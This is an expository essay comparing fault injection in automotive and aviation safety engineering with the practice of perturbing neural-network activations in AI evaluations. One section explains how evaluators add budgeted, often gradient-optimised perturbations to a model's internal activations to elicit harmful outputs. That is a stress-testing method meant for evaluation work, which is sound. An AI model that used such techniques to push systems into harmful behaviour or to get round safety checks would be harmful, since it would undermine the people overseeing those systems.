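# Fault injection in safety-critical engineering as a precedent for attacks on neural activations

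## What it means to inject a fault, and what it means to perturb an activation

Fault injection is the practice of deliberately breaking part of a machine to find out how the rest reacts. Engineers flip bits in a controller's memory, force wrong voltages onto the pins of a chip or put a processor under a beam of heavy ions, and then record what happens. Builders of cars, aircraft and secure chips all do it. More recently, people who evaluate AI models have started doing something that looks similar. They change the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its answer, and look for bad behaviour that ordinary prompts did not bring out. Engineers have had decades to work out what such a test shows, but whether AI evaluators can borrow their conventions depends on what each group corrupts and why.

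Testers inject faults inside a system partly because they cannot try every input. Two 32-bit sensor readings alone allow about 18 billion billion combinations. Also, the code that protects a system from its own errors hardly runs in normal use, because the inputs it is meant to handle are faults, as Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues point out in *Comparison of Physical and Software-Implemented Fault Injection Techniques* (2003).

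### From fault to error to failure

A car is on cruise control at 100 km/h. Its controller keeps the measured speed in a register, a small store inside the processor, as the binary number 01100100 (64 + 32 + 4). A charged particle passes through the chip and flips the bit worth 64, so the register now holds 36. The controller subtracts 36 from the set speed, calculates a false shortfall of 64 km/h, and commands a large torque from the engine, which makes the car surge forward.

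In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the error. In the car, the particle strike is the fault, the 36 in the register is an error, the torque command computed from it is a further error, and the surge is the failure. Because the cause is "adjudged", people can disagree about which cause is the fault. If the register had no error-correcting code, an investigator could fairly blame that instead. The definitions allow this because they count a vulnerability as an internal fault that lets an external fault do harm.

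Whether something is called a fault or a failure also depends on where the boundary of the system is drawn. The guideline volume of ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles, treats a component's failure as a fault in the larger system that contains it (ISO, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, 2018). The supplier of the speed controller would call the wrong torque command a failure, while the car maker, looking at the whole vehicle, would call it a fault.

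Most errors never lead to a failure. An experiment in *Reducing Critical Failures for Control Algorithms Using Executable Assertions and Best Effort Recovery*, by Vinter, Aidemark and colleagues, gives a good idea of how many do. They ran an engine-speed controller on a processor built for spacecraft, connected it to a simulated engine, and flipped one randomly chosen bit at a random moment in each of 9,290 runs.

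| What happened after the flip | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No wrong output, and nothing caught | 6,863 | 74% |
| The processor's own checks caught the error | 1,961 | 21% |
| A wrong throttle angle reached the engine | 466 | 5% |

In 1,130 of the 6,863 harmless runs, the wrong value was still in the processor when the run ended. In the others, the program had overwritten it or its effects had otherwise vanished. Of the 466 wrong outputs, 416 barely disturbed the engine and 50 disturbed it badly. In 11 of those 50, the throttle stuck fully open or fully shut until the end of the ten-second run.

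The reason why those 50 were so bad lies in the control law. At each cycle, 15.4 milliseconds long, the controller computes the throttle angle as

u = K·e + x

where e is the gap between wanted and measured speed, K is a constant, and x is a running total of past gaps. A wrong speed reading affects e for one cycle, and then a fresh measurement replaces it. A wrong x feeds into the next x, and the one after. Vinter and colleagues traced most of the severe failures to the piece of cache memory that held x. (By that logic the cruise control above would mostly recover from its bad reading. For a sustained surge the particle would have to hit a value that the program carries forward.)

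They then added range checks to the program, with a fallback to the previous cycle's values, and injected 2,372 more flips. Four severe failures remained, none of them with a stuck throttle. In one failure that the checks missed, x had jumped from about 10 degrees to 69, which is still within the throttle's valid range of 0 to 70 degrees.

### Random failures and systematic ones

A particle strike happens by chance. *ISO 26262 Definitions*, by the software maker Ansys, describes two kinds of failure in the standard's terms. A random hardware failure occurs unpredictably during the life of a part but follows a probability distribution, and engineers can predict its rate with reasonable accuracy. A systematic failure has a deterministic cause in development, manufacturing or maintenance, and engineers fix it by changing the design or the process.

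Suppose a programmer stores the car's speed in an eight-bit register in steps of half a kilometre per hour. Eight bits count up to 255, so the register wraps around to zero just above 127.5 km/h. At 130 km/h it holds 4, which the controller reads as 2 km/h, and the car surges much as it did after the particle strike. This time the surge happens in every car of that model whenever the driver goes fast enough. According to ISO, all software faults are systematic in this sense, and so are some hardware faults.

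Two identical controllers that check each other will catch most particle strikes, since the same bit is unlikely to flip in both, but they will miss the wrapped register because both will report 2 km/h. Arlat explains in *Dependable Computing and Assessment of Dependability* that the channels need different designs to protect against design faults and deliberate attacks. A failure rate is meaningful for a worn transistor, but for a wrong line of code it is meaningful only alongside how often drivers meet the condition that triggers the fault. Unwanted behaviour that training has left in a neural network is much more like the wrapped register than the particle strike, because every copy of the network has it.

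### Injecting the fault, or just the error

An engineer can reproduce the first surge in a laboratory in two ways. She can put the chip under an ion beam and wait for a particle to hit the register, which injects the fault. Or she can stop the processor, write 36 into the register and let the processor resume, which injects the error without the fault. Arlat describes the field as gradually moving from injecting faults to injecting errors, mainly because physical injectors are hard to design and physical experiments are hard to carry out. Engineers commonly call both methods "fault injection". The definition for automated driving from the British standards body BSI (2023) covers the "deliberate insertion of faults, errors or failures".

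Error injection doesn't show that a real fault could cause the injected error. An ion beam produces only states that radiation can produce, but a tester typing in values can create any state, and so has to argue separately that something real could have left a 36 in that register. Engineers call this the problem of representativeness.

The techniques differ mostly in where they sit between those two poles. Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer's *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* describes probes that push extra current into a chip's pins, and sockets between chip and circuit board that force chosen logic values onto them. Heavy ions and electromagnetic fields disturb the inside of the chip without touching it. Engineers like them because they mimic natural faults, though nobody can control exactly when an ion arrives or which bit it flips. Before any hardware exists, designers inject faults into a simulation.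 Software can overwrite registers or memory while the program runs, either when a timer goes off or when execution reaches a chosen instruction. This is cheap and precise, but software cannot access every part of the chip, and the extra code may disturb the program under test. Code mutation changes the program before it starts, and some versions imitate programmers' mistakes. Vinter and colleagues used the scan chains that chip makers build in for factory testing to read out the processor's internal state, invert one bit and write the state back.

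### The parts of an injection experiment

In *Fault injection for dependability validation*, Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990) proposed testing fault-tolerant computers by physically injecting faults into a prototype. The scheme associated with this line of work, FARM, has four parts. F is the set of faults to inject. A, for activations, is the set of data that keeps the system busy during the test. R is the set of readouts, the raw observations from each run, and M is the set of measures the tester computes from the other three.

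In the engine experiment, F consisted of single bit flips in 2,250 places on the processor, at any instruction of the program. A was a ten-second drive under a varying load, in which the target speed jumped from 2,000 to 3,000 revolutions per minute halfway through. R was the logged state and output of each run, which the team compared with those of a run with no flip, and M was the set of percentages in the table above. Together, F and A make up most of what engineers call a fault model, a written statement of what they inject, where, when and under what workload.

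In Arlat's scheme, "activation" means that the workload triggers the fault. The program reaches the corrupted instruction or reads the corrupted value, and an error results. Until then the fault is dormant. Readers from machine learning may misread the term, which here has nothing to do with neurons.

Dormant faults can distort an experiment. In *Evaluating Distortion in Fault Injection Experiments*, van der Kouwe, Giuffrida and Tanenbaum measured which parts of several common programs run under typical test workloads. Over fifty runs each with similar workloads, the file compressor bzip2 executed 74.1% of its code, while gzip, another file compressor, executed 43.0%. A fault in the unexecuted code has no effect. That code is also not a representative sample of the program, since it includes parts that are hard to reach, such as error handling. So even if a tester injects a realistic mix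 of faults, the ones that are triggered may be quite unrepresentative of real faults.

There is also a limit on what M can contain. Arlat breaks the chance of a failure into a product:

Pr(failure) ≈ Pr(fault) × Pr(error | fault) × Pr(failure | error)

where the bar means "given". Fault injection sets the first factor to one by force, and error injection sets the first two. The 5% in the engine experiment is the chance of a wrong output given that one bit, drawn evenly from the accessible places and moments, has already flipped. It says nothing about how often bits flip on the road. For the same reason Hsueh and colleagues warn that injection cannot supply figures such as the mean time between failures. An engineer who needs those, for instance to meet the probabilistic targets that ISO 26262 sets for random hardware failures, has to bring the fault rate from somewhere else.

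### Perturbing a neural activation

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights that stay fixed after training, applies some simple further operations and passes a new list to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and they change with every prompt. A language model produces one list of activations, or vector, for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer, and each vector may have several thousand entries.

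Call one of these vectors h. To perturb it, the tester adds another vector d of the same length:

h′ = h + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖d‖ is the size of d, usually its ordinary geometric length, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the test allows. The remaining layers then run as usual on h′. The budget is necessary because without it the tester could replace the network's internal state and get nearly any output. A single bit flip has a natural unit, but the tester has to choose ε, perhaps as a fraction of the typical length of h.

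Engineers would call perturbing an activation error injection, because the tester writes a wrong internal state directly instead of causing it through a fault. The four parts of the FARM scheme carry over easily. F is the set of permitted vectors d, together with the layers and tokens where the tester may add them. A is the set of prompts, R is the model's output, and M might be the share of answers that are harmful.

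The effect of a perturbation depends heavily on how the tester picks d. The tester can draw a direction at random and scale it to the budget, or search for the d that does the most damage. Let L be a score for how badly the model behaves, and let g be its gradient at h, which points in the direction that raises L fastest. For a small d, L changes by about g·d. The worst d within the budget points along g and raises L by about ε‖g‖. In a space with many dimensions, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to g, so a random d typically moves L by only about ε‖g‖/√n, up or down, where n is the number of entries in h. With n = 4,096, random noise would need a budget 64 times as large to have the same effect. This approximation breaks down for larger d, and real searches take many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and pulling d back whenever it leaves the budget. The gap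 is still large enough that "the model withstood perturbations of size ε" means little unless the reader knows how the perturbations were chosen.

Testing random choices of d gives an estimate of how often a disturbance of that size does harm, as the random bit flips did for the engine. Comparing these results with those for an optimised d also shows whether the harm depends on the optimised direction or occurs with any disturbance of the same size. A harmful d found by optimisation shows that at least one harmful disturbance exists within the budget. Failing to find one doesn't rule it out, because a better search might succeed.

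Hardware engineers know this difference from their own work. In the engine experiment, 11 flips out of 9,290 jammed the throttle, but someone who had read the program could have targeted x directly. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, search for the flips that matter most in networks that help steer and brake cars. The weights of these networks are stored in ordinary memory chips, where cosmic radiation or a low supply voltage can flip a bit. Chance could therefore produce each of the flips their method finds, even if it rarely would. Evaluators who use an optimised d hope that it stands in for some input they have not thought of, but h + d may equally be a state that no prompt or hardware fault would ever produce.

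## ISO 26262: fault campaigns on automotive chips and software

Makers of brakes, airbags and engine controllers for production cars follow ISO 26262, which includes fault injection at almost every stage of testing. How strongly the standard recommends the method depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. Engineers write safety goals for a system, such as "the car must not speed up unless the driver or the cruise control calls for it". They then assign each goal an ASIL from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest, based on how bad the injuries could be, how often the dangerous situation comes up and how well a driver could keep control.

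### What the 2018 edition recommends

The edition in force dates from December 2018, though plenty of guides still quote the tables of 2011. For each test method ISO gives a grade at every ASIL: ++ for highly recommended, + for recommended, and o for no recommendation either way. Fault injection has these grades in the volumes on hardware (Part 5) and on the system as a whole (Part 4):

| What the test should show | A | B | C | D |
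|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware: safety requirements correctly and completely implemented | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Hardware with its software: safety requirements correctly implemented | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Hardware with its software: fault detection is effective | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| System: safety requirements correctly implemented | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| System: safety mechanisms work correctly and in time | + | + | ++ | ++ |
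| Vehicle: safety requirements correctly implemented | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Vehicle: safety mechanisms work correctly and in time | o | + | ++ | ++ |

Part 6, the software volume, also lists fault injection as a test method for single program units and for the software assembled from them.

Under most of these tables, ISO justifies fault injection as Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues do, by noting that safety mechanisms do not run in normal operation. At ASIL B, the grade for checking safety requirements drops from ++ at the hardware-software level to + at the system level, which ISO attributes in a note to the effort of injecting faults into a whole system. In the rows about safety mechanisms, the underlying requirement is only a recommendation at the lower ASILs, and at system level it is binding only at ASIL D.

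A system-level test can use only simple faults, such as holding one pin of a component at a fixed value. For bit flips and broken transistors inside a chip, ISO refers engineers to Part 11, a volume of guidelines on semiconductors first published in 2018. Part 11 contains no requirements. ISO describes it as a set of possible interpretations of the other volumes and accepts that other interpretations may also be suitable.

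Fault injection is not compulsory, even at ASIL D, but a developer who leaves it out must justify the decision. How she does so depends on how the table numbers its methods. The hardware table numbers them 1, 2 and 3, which means that all methods marked + or ++ apply, and a plain + creates the same duty as a ++. She can replace fault injection with another method and explain in writing why the substitute meets the requirement, or she can argue that her tests meet the requirement without the full set. The clause that introduces this table is milder and requires her only to consider the methods. The system and vehicle tables label their methods 1a, 1b and 1c, which makes them alternatives. She chooses a suitable combination, should prefer the methods with the higher grade, and must give a rationale for the combination, but she need not explain each missing method separately.

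ISO is preparing a third edition. On 14 October 2026 it opened twelve-week ballots on the drafts of Part 5 and Part 8, which covers supporting processes, so national standards bodies have until early January 2027 to vote. Part 11 was further behind in the spring, when ISO closed comments on a working draft. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the certification company UL told readers not to expect the finished standard before 2027. The 2018 text applies until the new edition is published.

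### Running a campaign on a chip

Suppose the cruise-control chip from the previous section has two identical processor cores. Both compute the torque command, and a comparator raises an alarm when their results differ. Engineers call this arrangement lockstep. They can run a campaign, a planned series of fault injections, on a simulation of the chip before it is manufactured.

The engineers start by listing the signal lines, registers and memory cells where a fault could occur. For each one they choose a fault model. A stuck-at fault holds a line permanently at 0 or 1, as a broken connection might. A transient fault flips a stored bit, which stays wrong until the program overwrites it. A block with half a million signal lines has a million possible stuck-at faults. There are even more possible transient faults, because the same bit can flip at any moment of the run.

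Fault models are abstractions, since a chip has too many possible physical defects for anyone to examine each one, and ISO 26262 limits the coverage engineers can claim as a result. If stuck-at faults cause 70% of some failure mode and short circuits cause the rest, and a safety mechanism catches 95% of the stuck-at faults but no shorts, then a campaign that injected only stuck-at faults would report 95% coverage, but the engineers may claim only 0.70 × 0.95, or about 67%.

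Next they run the workload once without any fault, as a reference called the golden run. They then repeat it with one fault at a time and compare the alarms and the outputs that matter for safety with the reference. Whether a fault has an effect can depend on the workload. Suppose the bit worth 64 in the speed register is stuck at 0. At 50 km/h the register should hold 00110010, in which that bit is already 0, so the fault changes nothing. At 100 km/h the bit should be 1, so the register reads 36 instead of 100.

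For each hazard, engineers set a fault tolerant time interval, which is how long a fault can be present in the car before it becomes dangerous. If detecting the fault and reacting to it takes longer than that, ISO 26262 does not allow them to treat the fault as covered, even if the alarm goes off reliably.

They then sort the faults into classes:

| Class | Meaning | Example on this chip |
|---|---|---|
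| Safe | Does not noticeably raise the risk of violating the safety goal | A stuck line in a port used only for debugging |
| Single-point | Violates the goal directly, and no safety mechanism guards the part | A flip in an unguarded register from which both cores read the speed |
| Residual | Violates the goal directly, because the part's safety mechanism misses it | A three-bit error that gets past the memory's error-correcting code |
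| Detected | A safety mechanism catches it in time | A flipped bit inside one core |
| Latent | Does no harm alone, but nobody notices it, and it becomes dangerous with a second fault | A comparator stuck at "no disagreement" |

The standard groups detected and latent faults as multiple-point faults because they do harm only in combination with another fault. It also has a class for faults the driver perceives, for instance because the car handles differently.

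A fault is easy to classify when the output is wrong, but much harder when the output is right and no alarm sounds. The fault may be safe, it may be latent, or the workload may never have used the faulty part. The dead comparator looks harmless in a campaign that injects one fault at a time, and engineers see the problem only if they break the comparator and then inject a second fault into one of the cores. According to Augusto da Silva (2022), in *EDA Tools and Methodologies for Reliable Nanoelectronic Systems*, experts still classify many of these cases by hand, which is slow, expensive and prone to mistakes. He first records which parts of the design the workload exercises, then uses that record to pick out elements in which a fault could not disturb a safety function. A formal verification tool then checks those candidates by analysing the circuit's logic. He also proposes classifying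 the same faults with several tools, because a bug in one tool could hide a dangerous fault, and a disagreement between tools would reveal it.

### From classes to coverage metrics

The classes feed two metrics. Both work with failure rates, for which engineers use the unit FIT, one failure per billion hours of operation. Let λ be the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware, and give the classes their own subscripts:

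Single-point fault metric = 1 − (λ_single-point + λ_residual) / λ

Latent-fault metric = 1 − λ_latent / (λ − λ_single-point − λ_residual)

The single-point fault metric is thus the share of the failure rate that cannot violate the safety goal on its own. The latent-fault metric takes what is left after removing the single-point and residual faults, and gives the share of it that does not stay hidden. ISO offers these targets, along with a third for the overall rate at which random hardware failures violate the goal:

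| | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent-fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| Violations of the safety goal | under 100 FIT | under 100 FIT | under 10 FIT |

ASIL A has no targets. The target for single-point faults is mandatory at C and D and recommended at B, while the target for latent faults is mandatory only at D. Developers may also derive their targets from a similar design that has proved trustworthy in use. A developer who misses a target does not automatically fail, but must explain why the system still achieves its safety goal, and someone must assess that rationale.

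Suppose the hardware has a total failure rate of 100 FIT, of which 40 FIT comes from safe faults and 60 FIT from faults that would be dangerous without safety mechanisms. A campaign shows that the mechanisms cover 98% of the dangerous faults, which leaves 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 FIT uncovered. The single-point fault metric is 1 − 1.2/100 = 98.8%, which meets the target for ASIL C but not D. If latent faults, most of them in the comparator, account for 12 FIT, the latent-fault metric is 1 − 12/98.8, or about 88%, which also meets the target for C but not D.

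The engineers could get this chip over the 99% line in several ways. They could raise coverage from 98% to 98.4%, which would be a real improvement. They could show that faults worth another 10 FIT are safe. The dangerous share would then fall to 50 FIT and the uncovered part to 1.0 FIT, so the chip would reach 99.0% without any change to the circuit. This is legitimate if those faults really are safe, and finding additional safe faults is part of what Augusto da Silva set out to do, but it makes the result depend on judgements about faults that had no visible effect. The engineers could also add 20 FIT of hardware whose faults are harmless. The uncovered part would still be 1.2 FIT, but out of a total of 120, which also gives 99.0%. ISO has reviewers check that nobody has inflated the total with unnecessary hardware. Wires and connectors, which fail far more often than chips, could also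 dominate the total and hide a badly protected processor, so separate targets for each kind of hardware may be appropriate.

Fault injection cannot provide the 100 FIT failure rate, which has to come from an industry handbook, statistics on parts that customers returned, or structured expert judgement. Ratios can stay accurate even when the underlying rates are wrong. If the handbook overstates every rate by a factor of ten, the single-point fault metric is still 98.8%, but the true rate of uncovered faults is 0.12 FIT rather than 1.2, against a limit of 10. ISO lists robustness against uncertain failure rates among the aims of the two metrics, and warns that even the limits in FIT are useful mainly for comparing a new design with existing ones.

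When the evidence for a part's failure rate is too weak to use, the developer has to propose an alternative, such as extra safety mechanisms. If she relies on these alone, their coverage of that part has to meet the metric's target by itself, which at ASIL D means covering 99% of the part's residual faults. The standard thus allows a strong safety mechanism to make up for not knowing how often a part fails.

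ISO 26262 treats latent faults with the same caution. An unsignalled fault can last for the rest of the car's life. If a fault turns on a warning lamp, the standard suggests assuming a repair after about 20 trips for an amber lamp and one trip for a red lamp. The target for latent faults applies even to a comparator with a failure rate of 12 FIT, which has only about a 0.012% chance of failing during 10,000 hours of driving. Judged by that figure alone, a second fault in a core would almost never occur after the comparator had failed.

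### How many injections are enough

At one minute per simulation, a million faults would keep a computer busy for nearly two years. Engineers therefore inject a random sample, and the usual formula for its size comes from work that Leveugle and colleagues published in 2009:

n = N / (1 + e² × (N − 1) / (t² × p × (1 − p)))

N is the number of faults on the list, n is the number to inject, e is the margin of error, and t is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The engineers want to estimate p, which could be, for example, the share of faults that escape detection. They don't know p in advance, so they set it to 0.5, the value that requires the largest sample.

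With a million faults and a margin of one percentage point, t² × p × (1 − p) is 0.9604 and e² × (N − 1) is almost exactly 100. The formula gives 1,000,000 / 105.12, or about 9,513 injections, which take less than a week. At this margin, even an endless list of faults would need only 9,604. Tightening the margin to a tenth of a percentage point raises the number for the million-fault list to about 490,000.

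Setting p to 0.5 is pessimistic when escapes are rare. If 1.2% of the faults on the list are dangerous and uncovered, as in the example above, a sample of 9,513 would contain about 114 of them, and the margin would be roughly 0.2 points, much smaller than planned. The engineers would report a single-point fault metric between 98.6% and 99.0%, but they still could not quite tell whether the chip falls short of ASIL D.

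That calculation gives every fault on the list the same failure rate. A memory cell and a logic gate may fail at different rates, so the engineers have to sample them separately or weight the results. If they have no data on how the failure rate divides among the failure modes, ISO lets them divide it evenly or use expert judgement supported by arguments. They then vary the division to see how much the coverage depends on it.

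A different calculation applies when engineers only want to show that coverage is above a threshold. They draw dangerous faults at random and hope that the safety mechanisms catch every one. If true coverage were 99%, the chance of 299 catches in a row would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%, and with lower coverage it would be smaller. So 299 injections without an escape support a claim of at least 99% coverage at 95% confidence. A claim of 99.9% takes 2,995. If one fault escapes, the engineers must count it, and they then need 473 injections to support 99%. They should decide on the larger number before they start.

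Both calculations depend on choosing faults at random from the list. If an engineer picks 299 faults that she expects to be difficult, and the mechanisms catch them all, the result is useful, but she can't use these calculations to get a coverage figure from it. No sample, however large, covers faults that the list leaves out.

### A software monitor that gave the wrong diagnosis

Hardware metrics are of little use for software, whose faults are systematic. In *On the Effective Use of Fault Injection*, Piper, Winter and colleagues from the Technical University of Darmstadt and General Motors tested a safety mechanism made almost entirely of software. They studied a commercial operating system built to AUTOSAR, a standard software architecture that lets carmakers run programs from several suppliers on one computer.

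When programs share a computer, a minor one can hang and make a critical one fail. AUTOSAR therefore includes timing monitors. One gives each task a budget of processor time and reports an error when the task exceeds it. Another limits how long a task may lock a shared resource. When a monitor reports an error, the operating system passes the error type to an error handler, which determines the response, such as stopping the task or shutting down the computer.

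The team loaded the operating system and an invented adaptive cruise control application onto an automotive microcontroller board. The application had six tasks that each ran every 10 or 40 milliseconds, and higher-priority tasks could always interrupt lower-priority ones. The team placed small pieces of injection code throughout the software in advance and switched them on or off from a connected computer, so they did not have to rebuild the program for every experiment.

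In one series, they trapped the task for manual propulsion in an endless loop 20 seconds into a 45-second drive. With monitoring disabled, the propulsion torque was wrong, as expected. The steering torque was also wrong from 20 to 28 seconds, and the braking torque from 37 to 44 seconds, even though they had not changed the steering or braking code. The manual part of both ran in a lower-priority task, which could no longer run because the loop occupied the processor. With monitoring enabled, the operating system stopped the looping task in every cycle, and steering and braking matched the golden run. Propulsion was still wrong because the monitor was designed to contain the error and could not repair a permanently broken task.

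For the other series, the team searched the source code for assumptions the programmers might have made, such as that an operation always succeeds or that a variable already has a value, and found eleven candidates for injection. One concerned the hardware timer that the two monitors share. When a task locks a resource, the operating system sets the timer to the processor time the task has left or the time it may hold the lock, whichever is shorter. Piper and colleagues wondered whether some combination of timings could leave the processor-time monitor switched off afterwards.

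To find out, they put an endless loop in the stretch of code where the task holds the lock. In each run they also wrote a different lock budget directly into the operating system's memory, some shorter than the processor-time budget and some longer. About half the runs should have ended with a lock error and half with a processor-time error. The monitors detected an error at the right moment in every run, but they labelled every error as a lock error.

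Some of the injected budgets were ones that the official configuration tool does not permit, such as a lock budget longer than the task's whole processor-time budget. The team traced the cause of the wrong label and found that it can also occur with valid settings. The operating system gives the wrong label whenever a task runs out of processor time while holding a lock that it could have kept for longer. Suppose a task has a processor-time budget of 10 milliseconds and may hold a lock for 4. If it takes the lock after using 8 milliseconds, it has 2 left, and when these run out the operating system reports a lock error to the handler. A handler that chooses its response by the type of error may then choose the wrong one. The vendor reproduced the problem, acknowledged it as a bug and fixed it in later releases.

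A test that only counted detected errors would have given this product a perfect score. The team found the bug because they had worked out beforehand which label each run should produce. They needed only about 200 experiments, while large studies use hundreds of thousands. The experiments were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often the bug would affect a driver, but a single demonstration of a systematic fault is enough to justify a repair.

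Piper and colleagues complain that the standard strongly recommends fault injection but explains it poorly. For timing monitors, ISO and AUTOSAR provide little more than a list of effects: blocked execution, deadlock, livelock (in which tasks keep reacting to each other without making progress), badly allocated processor time and faulty synchronisation. At best, this list suggests what to inject, and testers still have to decide where and when. The team think this is partly why earlier AUTOSAR studies mostly used bit flips and corrupted data values, which poorly imitate a task that runs too long. Field data would be needed to tell whether an endless loop imitates real timing bugs well. They were writing about the 2011 edition. The 2018 edition added the guidelines on semiconductors, which are of little help to someone testing an operating system.

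### The conventions this case establishes

Before the first injection, an automotive tester writes down the fault model and what the safety mechanism should do, which can include diagnosing the fault correctly as well as raising an alarm. She keeps a fault-free "golden run" for comparison. She classifies every fault she injects, even those with no visible effect. The pass mark is higher for more dangerous systems and does not depend on the results. If she departs from a recommended method or misses a target, she writes down her reasons for someone else to assess.

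The way a tester chooses faults determines what she may claim. A random sample from a stated list of faults supports a coverage percentage for that list, with a margin of error and a confidence level. Faults chosen by reading the code can prove that a defect exists. If she reached the defect through a state that the product's own tools forbid, she has to trace the cause and show that it also operates in states the product can actually reach, as Piper and colleagues did.

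## Aircraft: corrupted flight-control data and the radiation tests of a safety-critical bus

Computers in aircraft suffer more bit flips than computers in cars because there is less air above them to stop radiation from space. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from outside the solar system, hit the upper atmosphere and knock loose other particles, including neutrons. At 37,000 feet there are about 83 times as many neutrons as on the ground in New York, according to accident-investigation data quoted by The Soft Error Experts (2012), a blog about radiation faults in chips. A neutron that hits an atom in a chip can release enough charge to flip a stored bit. Engineers call such a flip a single-event upset. The broader term, single-event effect, also covers permanent damage to the chip from a particle strike.

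Aircraft makers expect these bit flips and try to design systems in which no single flip matters. Wrong data still moved an airliner's elevators in 2008 and again in 2025, though investigators have not proved that radiation caused either incident.

### The A320 recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet, in smooth air, when its nose suddenly dropped and it lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), as reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, from the French accident investigation agency BEA, adds that the autopilot corrected the dive after four or five seconds.

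In an A320, the pilots' commands go to computers, which move the control surfaces. Two of these are the elevator and aileron computers (ELACs). The elevators, on the tail, raise and lower the nose, and the ailerons, on the wings, roll the aircraft. According to the BEA, the dive probably happened during an ELAC switchover.

On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. According to the company's instructions to airlines, *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025), the problem affected the ELAC B version of the computer when it ran software version L104. Earlier software on the same hardware was safe. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025), issued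 the same day, required airlines to fix each affected aircraft before its next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop.

The fix was to go back to the previous software, L103+. Mechanics either uploaded it or swapped the computers for ones that already had it, which Airbus estimated would take three hours of labour per aircraft. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and by 1 December 2025 Airbus counted fewer than 100 that still needed the fix. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft, but the agency expected only about 550 of them to need the change. Airbus had designed L104 as a safety improvement to protect against loss of control in flight, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*.

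The case for radiation is an argument by elimination. *Single Event Upset*, an article from SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors the sun, reports that Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft computers and hydraulics, and ruled out everything except a particle strike. The official documents do not describe an experiment in which a flipped bit reproduced the dive. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (July 2026) replaced the emergency order and allowed newer approved ELACs as well as L103+, but it still called the malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". The NTSB has not finished its investigation.

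Solar radiation was probably not the cause. Clive Dyer, a radiation expert at the University of Surrey, told Space.com in *Struck by a cosmic ray* that solar radiation that day was unremarkable, and he suspects a cosmic ray. SIDC reached the same conclusion. The particle's source makes little difference to what an ELAC tester injects, because the flipped bit is the same either way, but it greatly affects how often flips occur. During a solar storm on 11 November 2025, radiation at flight altitude rose to nearly ten times its normal level, and memory in aircraft may have had around 60 errors per hour per gigabyte. At that rate, a computer with one megabyte of memory would have an error about every 17 hours. If flips in two redundant computers are independent, a tenfold rise in the rate makes it a hundred times as likely that both have one within the same short interval.

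New software can make an aircraft more vulnerable to radiation because the program running on the ELAC B influences whether a flipped bit affects the elevator. The program doesn't change how often particles hit the computer. In the terms of the first section, a particle strike would be a random fault, while the weakness in L104 was a systematic fault that every affected aircraft shared.

Dewi Daniels, an engineer who helped write the main standard for aircraft software, describes the usual defences in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026). Error-correcting memory repairs many bit flips but does not protect the registers and cache inside the processor. The main defence is redundancy, for example three computers that do the same calculation and a voter that picks the majority result. Software can add another layer. For the landing gear of the Airbus A380, Daniels and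 his colleagues stored every critical value three times, with all the bits of one copy inverted. The value 01100100, for example, would be stored twice as 01100100 and once as 10011011. If a flip corrupted one copy, the program could restore it from the others. The program also counted the corruptions it found, providing field data that an injection experiment cannot supply.

Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other computers did not cross-check and that had too little protection of this sort, but he calls this a guess. Semiconductor Engineering's *Airbus A320 Recall* instead attributes the failure to a particular combination of inputs that the software mishandled, and argues that random fault injection could easily have missed it. No official document supports that diagnosis, but the argument about random injection holds for any system with a rare weak spot.

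### Qantas flight 72 and a filter with a gap

The upset of 7 October 2008 was much more violent. A Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when it pitched down hard enough to throw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB)'s final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), reports that at least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. The aircraft dropped 650 feet, and then another 400 feet in a second dive less than three minutes later.

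The A330 had three air data inertial reference units, which measure its speed, altitude and attitude. They also supply the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls, so the flight-control computers push the nose down. Two minutes before the first dive, one unit began to send brief wrong values, or spikes, flagged as valid. Many arose when the unit's processor attached one quantity's label to another's value, as if it had sent the altitude labelled as an angle. The other two units worked normally throughout.

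The designers had prepared for wrong readings. Normally the computers used the average of the angles from units 1 and 2. If one of the two differed a lot from the other readings, they ignored the new data for 1.2 seconds and used a value stored from before. For example, if the true angle is 2 degrees and unit 1 sends a single spike of 50, the computers use the stored 2 degrees for 1.2 seconds, and by the time they return to live data it is correct again. But if a second spike arrives 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers have just stopped using the stored value, so they use the false reading. On flight 72, the computers responded to such a spike by commanding a dive.

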